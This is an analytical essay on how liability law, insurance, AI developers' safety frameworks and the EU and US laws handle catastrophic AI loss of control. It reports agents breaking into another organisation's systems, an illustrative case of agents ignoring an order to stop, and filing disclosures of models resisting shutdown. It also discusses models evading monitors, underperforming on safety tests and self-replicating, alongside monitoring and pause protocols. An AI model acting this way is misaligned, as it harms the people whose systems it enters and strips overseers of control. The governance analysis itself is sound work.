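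The people who run AI companies might fear more for themselves than for the company, but that fear evidently isn't always enough to stop them from building AI they consider dangerous. An executive who expects to die in a catastrophe has a reason to prevent it, and this incentive, unlike the others, requires neither a solvent company nor a working court. Yet Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, continues to build AI despite putting the probability that it destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026).

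An executive's fear of dying in an AI disaster can be a weak motive for preventing one. An executive who believes rivals would build the same system anyway gains little safety by stopping. A self-interested executive gives their own death the same weight whether the disaster kills a thousand people or everyone. The motive is also weak when the victims are far away, since an AI failure that shut down hospitals on another continent could kill many people without endangering anyone at the developer.

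Criminal law can create personal consequences for people when an accident itself would not. Shavell suggests that the threat of prison could influence people who would not take enough care if only their assets were at stake. Courts can still impose prison sentences after a company has gone bankrupt, but not if the disaster leaves no functioning courts. Shavell also notes that criminal penalties are costly for society to impose.

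### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. He would therefore make developers pay before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have been much worse, a court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer had risked.

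In the worked example, the developer ignores $9.5 billion of expected harm a year. If smaller accidents with the same cause have a 20% probability each year, punitive damages of $47.5 billion per accident would cover that amount on average, and the developer could just about pay them. If the probability were 5%, the damages would have to be $190 billion, nearly four times the developer's assets. The probability must be at least 19% a year for this developer to be able to pay damages that cover all the harm it ignores.

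Making a developer pay after a near miss has the advantage that the money changes hands before the catastrophe, so the company and the courts only have to exist at the time of the near miss, even if they would not survive the disaster. But the first serious failure might be the catastrophe itself. In a blog post for LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil acknowledges that liability works badly for these huge risks if warning shots are unlikely.

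Near misses in the wider sense are not rare. Anthropic disclosed in its filing that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The break-in at Hugging Face, over which California is suing OpenAI, could also count. A court would find it harder to judge how much such an incident shows about the chance of a catastrophe. Developers might also learn to prevent the small incidents that trigger damages without making a large one less likely.

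Weil argues in a commentary for LawAI that judges could adapt existing liability law to do this. US judges would have to depart a long way from current practice, because the Supreme Court indicated in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. A near miss that did $100 million of damage would then bring less than $1 billion in punitive damages, against the $47.5 billion that the example requires. Weil's proposal also includes strict liability and a duty to buy insurance, with the amount rising as a model's potentially dangerous capabilities increase, according to a Harvard (2026) notice for one of his talks.

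### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

Insurance can also make the developer bear the cost of a disaster in advance, because it pays a premium every year whether or not anything goes wrong. If an insurer could cover the whole $1 trillion and charged exactly the expected loss, the premium would be $10 billion. Spending $2.16 billion on safety could reduce the premium to $3.16 billion, so the developer would choose to spend the amount that is best for society.

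A judgment-proof company, one with too few assets to pay for all the harm it might cause, will not buy liability insurance voluntarily. Someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends 70% of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on somebody else. This is the case for making insurance compulsory, but in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve safety only when insurers can observe how careful a company is. If they cannot, the company pays the same premium however it behaves, and insurance weakens its reasons to take care.

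An insurer can see whether a factory has sprinklers, but it is harder to tell whether a developer's tests would catch an agent that behaves well only while someone is watching. Insurers also lack historical data on loss of control, which makes it hard to calculate a premium.

Even a well-informed insurer could not cover the whole harm. If the developer with $50 billion bought a $20 billion policy, the share of the harm that somebody had a financial reason to prevent would rise from 5% to 7%. Insurers are judgment-proof too. They have no reason to charge for losses above a policy's limit, or for a disaster after which no court could make them pay.

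The nuclear industry has dealt with a similar shortfall since the 1950s. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor operators to buy private insurance and, in its current form, to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident at any operator's plant. The two layers together cap the operators' liability at roughly $16 billion. Europe's Paris Convention system has three layers, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists them as at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member countries together.

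*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes the same arrangement for developers of the most capable AI models. After a "Critical AI Occurrence", the developer would be liable whether or not it had been careless. Victims could claim only against the developer, which would have to carry insurance. The paper argues that this would make the developer take more of the potential harm into account than it does now, even though a cap on liability seems to invite recklessness. Bankruptcy already caps the developer's liability, and the proposed cap would be well above what the developer could pay and combined with compulsory insurance.

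That reply is correct but incomplete. With a $100 billion cap and matching insurance, the developer in the example would count 10% of the harm instead of 5%. But insurers could probably supply only about $20 billion of that cover, and a government would have to guarantee most of the rest. Unless the government charged the developer for the guarantee, taxpayers would bear that risk without being paid for it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* adds that the parties could disagree about what counts as an insurable AI incident, whereas a release of radiation is comparatively easy to identify.

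*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that capping a company's liability does not limit the harm it can cause. Removing the cap does not ensure that the company can pay, either. Japanese law made the owner of the Fukushima nuclear plant liable without limit, but the company could not pay for the 2011 disaster alone, and the government took majority control of it the following year. State backing of this kind can compensate victims after a company fails, but not if the disaster also destroys the state's ability to collect taxes and run courts.

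### What insurers and European law cover now

Insurers have been moving away from AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the US insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. Other insurers do sell AI cover, such as Munich Re, which has insured companies since 2018 against AI products that perform worse than promised. But that is a narrow commercial risk compared with agents escaping into other people's computers.

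Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* that Anthropic tells investors its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, and that even the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe. Anthropic's insurance also did not fully cover a non-catastrophic loss, its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

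When insurance runs out, victims depend on what the law lets them claim from the developer. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and treats software, including AI, as a product. Where technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage. The directive also ends EU countries' right to cap a manufacturer's total liability for a series of identical products.

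However, only individuals can claim under the directive. They can recover losses from death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm, and from damage to private property and private data. The victim in case A is an organisation, so it could not claim. Its customers might have a claim if the agents had destroyed their private files, but probably not if the agents had only copied them. The developer could also argue that it never put the agents on the market. In case B, where firms can no longer take decisions back from AI systems, someone wrongly refused a loan could not claim because the directive does not cover purely financial losses.

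In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped with some of these claims by making it easier to get evidence from AI companies and to prove that their carelessness caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. The organisation in case A therefore has to rely on the ordinary negligence rules of whichever country hears its case.

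None of these rules changes the judgment-proof problem. They determine which victims can claim and how much they must prove, but victims who win still can't collect more than the company and its insurers can pay.

### What developers tell their investors

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must list the main risks of investing in it. This list of "risk factors" is the closest thing to a risk register that outsiders can usually read, although it includes no ratings or risk owners. Anthropic's list takes up 93 of the 335 pages in its October 2026 filing, according to Ortutay, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX.

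Anthropic includes loss of control among the risks in its SEC filing. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes a warning that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". The causes Anthropic gives include misalignment and self-preserving behaviour. Nolan quotes a more specific warning about internal deployment. Anthropic's models write much of its code and do some of its safety research, and misaligned behaviour in that work could result in "models operating outside of our intended controls". Mills adds that the company describes AI models, including its own, attempting to resist being shut down.

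Anthropic describes the danger as a harm to both the public and shareholders. It writes of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but when explaining why investors should care, it focuses on the company. A severe incident could harm customers and the public while exposing Anthropic to liability, regulatory costs and a loss of trust, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

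The filing is only weak evidence for the premise that a register counts harm to others only as far as it threatens the company, because securities law requires companies to tell investors how a disaster would affect their money. A company could still keep a much broader list of risks for its own managers. The filing does disprove the simpler suspicion that developers leave loss of control out of their lists because it is too speculative.

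Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger in the filing. He complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary. The central passage does begin "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", and it doesn't make clear whether the company shares them.

By comparison, the AI section of Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2024 warns of flawed algorithms, biased data and harmful output. It mentions possible harm to individuals and society, but under a heading about reputational damage, competitive harm and legal liability for Microsoft. It does not describe a system that people can no longer direct or shut down. Part of the difference is that the report came out two years before the break-in at Hugging Face. Microsoft also has a large business outside AI,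 so an AI accident would have to be very serious to threaten the whole company.

Anthropic's list also includes the cost of being careful. EconoTimes reports that the company may delay, restrict or cancel a model if its evaluations show more testing is needed, and warns that this could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships. Both an accident and the effort to prevent it are therefore risks for shareholders. In the worked example, shareholders bear the full cost of a delay but only part of the cost of a catastrophe, which is a reason to worry about how a company would balance the two risks.

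Anthropic's legal form is supposed to counteract this. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated public purpose. Its directors can therefore spend more on safety than the formula predicts without breaching their duty to stockholders. But under Delaware law, which governs the company, only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the balance. The people who would suffer in a catastrophe cannot bring such a suit unless they own enough shares.

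## How developers' safety frameworks classify loss of control

The leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies that set out the severe dangers they test for and what they do when they find them. In most frameworks, the developer sets capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon, and promises extra safeguards for any model that reaches one.

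Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The first frameworks were voluntary, but California and the EU now attach legal duties to such frameworks. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all issued new versions since that study, and they classify loss of control quite differently.

### Whose losses count

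OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote later to meet its legal duties, has a much lower threshold that includes the risk of a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. An accident that killed 500 people and cost $10 billion would count as severe under the newer document but not under the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI acknowledges that the definitions may differ because it uses the *Preparedness Framework* for its own approach to the most serious risks.

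Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, without figures, and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. Anthropic deals with the numerical definitions in law separately. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers severe harm, and its April 2026 version added a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe.

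These definitions don't mention the developer's profits, legal costs or reputation. In this kind of document, a company therefore counts harm to others whether or not that harm threatens the company, though in some internal risk registers it may count such harm only as far as it does.

A developer can still count its own interests among the benefits it weighs against risk. Anthropic weighs the risks of its models against their benefits to the world, and when it justifies going ahead by comparison with competitors, those benefits can include "considerations related to our mission". Google DeepMind wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". A developer that believes its own success is good for humanity can count its commercial progress as a public benefit.

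### Four places for one danger

| Framework | Harm that counts | Where loss of control appears | What the developer does at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, July 2026 | Existential threats, destabilisation of global systems | Under misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and under automated research | Reports publicly on abilities, tendencies, monitoring and risk; for automated research, also logs and analyses all critical AI development |
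| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No category of its own; partly under AI self-improvement and cybersecurity | At "High", adds safeguards; at "Critical", halts development until it has specified adequate ones |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Includes over 50 deaths or $1 billion from one incident | A category of its own, with three tiers | Withholds the model if the residual risk is above an acceptable level |
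| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, April 2026 | Severe harm, with a lower tier for significant harm | Together with machine learning research | Reduces the risk before external release and high-risk internal use, but not before further development |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses almost the plain definition of loss of control. The category includes a model evading its developer's controls or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The framework assigns tiers based on both a model's skill and its ability to avoid detection. At tier 2, a model does long and complex work about as well as an expert and can reliably evade several methods of detection. At tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is escaping control.

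OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, apart from the parts about self-improvement. The tiers fit case A poorly, because the escaped agents there openly ignore an order to stop, while the tiers mostly measure whether a model could hide what it was doing.

Anthropic divides the danger between two thresholds. One covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity to act on their own and deceive. A system crosses this threshold when it could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Breaking into a stranger's computers would not by itself put the agents in case A over the threshold, but it would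 be useful evidence about how they tend to behave.

Anthropic's other threshold concerns AI that automates research, with AI research as the main test. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years of progress in one. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. In a year at double speed, it would have to grow 9 × 9 = 81 times.

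In April 2026, Google DeepMind combined machine learning research and misalignment into a single domain, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of that update. Google DeepMind says models that are good at AI research might, if badly managed, reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks. The update also added a lower threshold for stealth and situational awareness (a model's understanding of its own circumstances, such as whether somebody is testing it). A model can reach that threshold and still pose an acceptable risk if Google DeepMind judges it very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous.

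Tying loss of control to research ability makes some sense, because an AI system that can build better AI systems could advance beyond its overseers' ability to control it. But a model may be mediocre at research and excellent at hacking. The agents in case A need hacking skill and a disregard for instructions, and they could have both long before they could run a research laboratory.

### How OpenAI's entry tests treat the two cases

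The *Preparedness Framework* has three main categories, which OpenAI calls Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A danger has to pass five tests to become one. OpenAI defines them roughly as follows:

- **Plausible:** somebody can describe how the AI capability would lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests of the capability closely track the potential for that harm.
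- **Severe:** the harm could be large enough to meet the framework's definition of severe harm.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to put it right.

OpenAI places several abilities that matter for loss of control in its Research Categories, a class below the Tracked Categories. They include a model's ability to act for long periods without direction, underperform on safety tests, undermine safeguards, and copy itself while resisting shutdown. OpenAI studies these abilities, and some of them affect the safeguards it requires elsewhere, but they have no High or Critical thresholds of their own. An earlier version of the framework tracked a single category called Model Autonomy. OpenAI split it up in 2025, kept self-improvement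 as a Tracked Category, and moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to the Research Categories because it thought its accounts of how they would cause harm were not mature enough.

Case A easily passes the tests for plausibility and immediate effects. It also passes the novelty test, which takes into account who carries out the attack. Human criminals could break into networks in 2021, but agents acting without anyone's direction are new. The severity test is harder to pass, because a break-in at one organisation would do far less than hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI could reply that it judges what a capability might lead to, and that the same agents could have reached a hospital network or a power grid.

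The measurability requirement is the main obstacle to including loss of control in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI can measure whether a model is able to break out of a network. It is harder to measure whether the model will ignore an order to stop, because that depends on its tendencies, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Admitting only measurable dangers keeps the framework practical, but it also excludes a danger that partly consists of models evading measurement.

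In practice, case A would fall under the cybersecurity category. A model reaches the High level in that category if it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI then requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal deployment, which is what case A calls for. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that the High level for self-improvement triggers only security controls. At least at that level, the framework therefore protects more against an agent that hacks well than against one that speeds up AI research.

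Case B, the gradual and irreversible handover of business decisions to AI, fits the criteria much less well. No test of a single model could measure how dependent its buyers have become. The harm builds up over years, so it would have to count as irremediable instead of instantaneous, which is hard to establish while people could still reverse it. It might also fail to count as severe, because a society could lose the ability to run its own affairs without sudden deaths or losses.

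OpenAI has already removed one danger of this type, dropping persuasion as a category in Version 2, partly because it believed that many of the problems needed solutions at a "systemic or societal level". Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue. OpenAI would probably say the same about Case B. This is a reasonable view of what one company can fix, but nobody else has been made responsible for the problem. Manipulation has since returned as a category in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which suggests that outside rules can bring a danger back into a company's framework.

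The other definitions do not cover case B either. Anthropic's misalignment threshold requires a system capable of sabotage, while the systems in case B follow their instructions. Google DeepMind mentions "structural risks" among the ways AI research ability could lead to harm, but the trigger is still research ability, which freight-scheduling software would not have. Case B also falls outside the definition in OpenAI's legal document, because each firm could still switch off its own model, even if doing so would put it out of business.

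### A threshold in use

OpenAI had to apply its Critical threshold in the summer of 2026. For cybersecurity, that level means a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general instruction. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that experts thought the models might have entered a category for which the company's own policy called for a halt.

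OpenAI gave its first Critical rating to an upcoming model called Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for the latest models the company meant to release. As of 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold, and many Astra workloads had stopped until engineers could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI wrote that the work had brought "great cost and delays". It gave both the Hugging Face break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons, so the slowdown cannot be attributed to the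 threshold alone. Still, it is good evidence that a developer's safety policy can affect what the developer does.

Some Astra training continued under stricter controls. This is consistent with the *Preparedness Framework*, which requires a halt only until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. But the 2025 text contains no such standard. OpenAI wrote then that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August, eleven days after concluding that Astra might have reached that level, it still described the update as future work. OpenAI therefore had to write the standard and decide whether its safeguards met it while both decisions were holding up its own research.

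OpenAI classified Astra as a cybersecurity danger, although much of its response concerned agents that act without permission. In the August post, it acknowledged that it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework. By late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* was arguing that companies should have to document safety in a structured way before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptable, of the kind that aviation and nuclear operators use. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework for them.

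### What a competitor's carelessness permits

All three companies allow themselves to take competitors into account. The idea behind this is marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond a chosen baseline, such as the models other companies already offer.

OpenAI may lower its safeguards in a category if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must announce it and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind considers what other public models can do when it judges the remaining risk of misuse. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if those models are equally capable and poorly protected. Anthropic can also rely on marginal risk, meaning the risk its model adds to what others already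 pose, but it must then publish an analysis of the competition and obtain approval at a higher level of the company. It has also promised to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms.

The reasoning works fairly well for misuse, since somebody who wants help with a cyberattack and can already get it from three models gains little from a fourth. But it works badly for loss of control. If three developers each run AI systems with an independent 1% chance per year of escaping control, the chance of at least one escape in a year is 2.97%. A fourth such developer raises it to 3.94%, an increase of 0.97 percentage points, which is almost as much risk as it would add if it were the only developer.

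Google DeepMind's text partly reflects this difference. It lists other companies' models among the considerations for misuse, but not for the harm that remains from AI research and misalignment. For both kinds of risk, however, it allows comparisons with competitors when the company decides how well to guard a model against theft. OpenAI's clause covers all its Tracked Categories, including self-improvement, without distinguishing between them.

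Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across the whole industry. OpenAI's requirement that its safeguards stay stronger than the competitor's slows this process but cannot stop it, because the competitor can lower its safeguards again. The condition about overall risk offers better protection if the company applies it honestly, but nobody can yet measure that risk well.

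### Anthropic's decision on pausing

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, made a much firmer promise. It set capability levels and the safeguards each one required, and it committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0 in February 2026 and presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent (Anthropic, 2026).

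The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from its stricter recommendations for the whole industry. At the misalignment threshold, for example, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe more likely. It expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it. More generally, it says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

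Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice depends on what the others do. If one careful developer paused while the rest carried on, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace of development, and the careful one would be unable to do safety research on the most advanced systems. The pause could therefore leave the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

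Two commitments to delay remain, both for models that have crossed the automated research threshold:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

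It may also pause in other circumstances, and it says it would strongly consider doing so, but it has not promised to.

The argument from competition has some force, because a promise that a company would break under pressure is worth little. Under the arrangement above, competitors at least know that Anthropic will match them if they are careful. However, the first commitment does not apply if several developers are close to the frontier, and the second does not apply if even one competitor is reckless or secretive. Neither would hold in the conditions most people would expect, which are a close race and at least one company neglecting safety.

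The case for one developer pausing alone is also strongest for loss of control. In the example with four developers, one that stopped would remove nearly all of the risk it had been adding, whatever the others did. Anthropic's conclusion therefore depends on a further claim, that its absence would increase the risk from the others by more than its own share. That could be true if its safety research helps everyone or its presence restrains the others, but Anthropic is judging a claim about its own importance.

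OpenAI's two-week pause in 2026 shows that a leading developer can stop some of its training without waiting for the others. But the pause was too short to show much about whether a company could survive stopping for a year.

Two months before the change, Stelling and colleagues argued that a framework should commit the company to pausing development or deployment whenever it cannot achieve the controls it needs. Anthropic's new policy does not meet that standard. A conditional promise also makes a company harder to hold to account. Outsiders could at least try to check whether Anthropic had the safeguards it had listed in advance, but they have much less chance of checking what it knows about its competitors.

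### The December 2025 grades

Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and sorted them into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. The study calculated that a company adopting the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, where the median was 20% and the combined best practices would score 75%. For risk analysis, the combined best practices would score only 39%, so copying existing practices would not be enough.

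Three weaknesses ran through the whole group, and all of them matter for loss of control:

- Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.
- Most scored near zero on commitments to find risks nobody had identified before. They concentrated on categories they already knew, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.
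- Safeguards against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped". Companies typically described research they hoped to do instead of measures they would take.

These scores are low, but the standard is demanding, and it comes from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors, and others. SaferAI, a research organisation, produced the study. The study acknowledges that scoring involves judgement. It covers only what companies put in writing, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The study also suggests that low scores may be natural in a field so much younger than aviation. These limitations don't much affect the finding on risk tolerance, because a reader can check it directly. OpenAI gives a size for severe harm but no probability, and Anthropic gives neither.

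The 2026 texts address some of these criticisms. Anthropic must now explain in regular public Risk Reports how it chose the threats it assesses, how much risk remains after its safeguards, and why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It must obtain an outside review when a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and leaves out important information. These requirements improve disclosure but set no maximum for the risk. Similarly, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes that company's new lower thresholds but finds that its framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

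OpenAI made the most concrete progress on loss-of-control safeguards, though outside its frameworks. OpenAI says that since the summer of 2026 it has required automated monitors to watch reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting a problem. If they report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within a further 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. In case A, this could make a team responsible for stopping the run, instead of leaving it to one engineer whose order goes unanswered.

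### Compared with a management standard

OpenAI lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the influences on its *Frontier Governance Framework*, but a safety framework starts from a short list of disasters for the public rather than from the company's own AI objectives, as the standard does. It also names some responses in advance, including a halt, whereas the standard leaves the company to devise them.

Frameworks also cover internal deployment better than ISO/IEC 42001, which a developer can adopt while leaving internal deployment out. OpenAI applies the *Preparedness Framework* to agents used only internally if they substantially advance what AI can do, and Anthropic's Risk Reports cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment than earlier ones. Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misalignment for high-risk internal use. A conscientious developer in case A would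 therefore have had more specific instructions from its framework than from the standard.

ISO/IEC 42001 is broader than the developers' safety frameworks. The hospital appointments agent would never come near a threshold for catastrophe, but it belongs in an impact assessment under the standard. Anthropic leaves such harms to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

The frameworks have the same weakness as the standard, because the company itself decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are adequate. Outside checks do little to change this. Anthropic commissions a third-party review about once a year, but the reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe.

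### Changing the terms

A developer can also rewrite its framework. Anthropic published five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The last changed the automated research threshold, which Anthropic had found difficult to define. If AI tools doubled the speed of research while a chip shortage halved it, progress would continue at its old rate. Anthropic decided that this would not count as a doubling of the pace, because such a trend would be more likely to continue than to accelerate. That is a sensible reading of "acceleration", but it means AI could take over much of the research without triggering this part of the threshold.

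Other changes have removed requirements. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the 2025 *Preparedness Framework* no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. Fortune quotes him as saying that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he was glad of the update overall. Stelling and colleagues found several cases of companies weakening commitments without a clear justification.

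Frequent revision can be justified, because nobody in 2023 could have written good rules for the agents of 2026. But a company that finds a rule burdensome also decides whether that rule was a mistake. Anthropic is more open about its revisions than most developers, and publishes a log of changes with its reasons. People whose computers an escaped agent might damage can read a new threshold on the day it takes effect, but Anthropic's policy gives them no part in setting it.

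## How laws classify loss of control and whom they make answer for it

Some of the dangers that developers address in their own safety frameworks are now also covered by laws, which developers can't rewrite as they can the frameworks. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all place duties on the developers of the most capable models, and all three consider harm to the public rather than to the developer. They differ in how severe the harm must be, and in whether the developer must reduce the danger or only explain what it does about it.

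| | Harm that counts | Loss of control in the text | Who checks | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | One of four risks that the Code requires providers to assess | The European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, or €15 million if that is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | Named in the rules on reporting incidents; the definition of risk refers to a model evading control | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the Attorney General enforces | $1 million per violation |
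| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Mostly follows California | Mostly follows California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Harm to people, society and national security | Named as a danger to prevent | Nobody, because it is guidance | None |

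### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines the term, and the European Commission's *Article 3* reproduces that definition with the Act's others.

The sentence first requires the risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A danger that ordinary models pose equally is therefore not systemic, however serious it is. In case A, agents break out of a developer's network and into another organisation's computers. That meets the condition if only a leading model could do it. But as ordinary models catch up, the same escape could stop meeting it, even though it would be no less harmful and probably more common.

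The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". The impact can come from how widely people use the models, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The list does not include the developer's own losses. Because foreseeable harm is enough, a developer can't wait for harm to occur before treating a risk as systemic.

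Finally, the effects must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the developer through the companies that build on its model to their customers. A flaw in a model used in thousands of businesses' products fits this condition well. Case A fits less well, because the agents went straight from the developer's computers to one victim. The developer could argue that the break-in was serious but not systemic. The Commission could reply that the same model, once released, would bring the same tendencies to every product built on it.

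The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the four duties that follow for the provider, the Act's term for the company that develops a model and puts it on the market:

- test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
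- protect the model and the computers it runs on against cyberattack.

The duty to mitigate is the most important of these for loss of control, because a company cannot satisfy it just by describing the danger. It covers risks from developing a model as well as from releasing and using it, but an exception for research before release leaves internal deployment open to dispute.

### What the Code of Practice adds

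The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* explains how to assess and mitigate a systemic risk, which Article 55 does not. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and other independent experts drafted the code for the Commission, which published it in July 2025.

The Code is voluntary, but a provider that does not follow it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance. By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the Commission's list.

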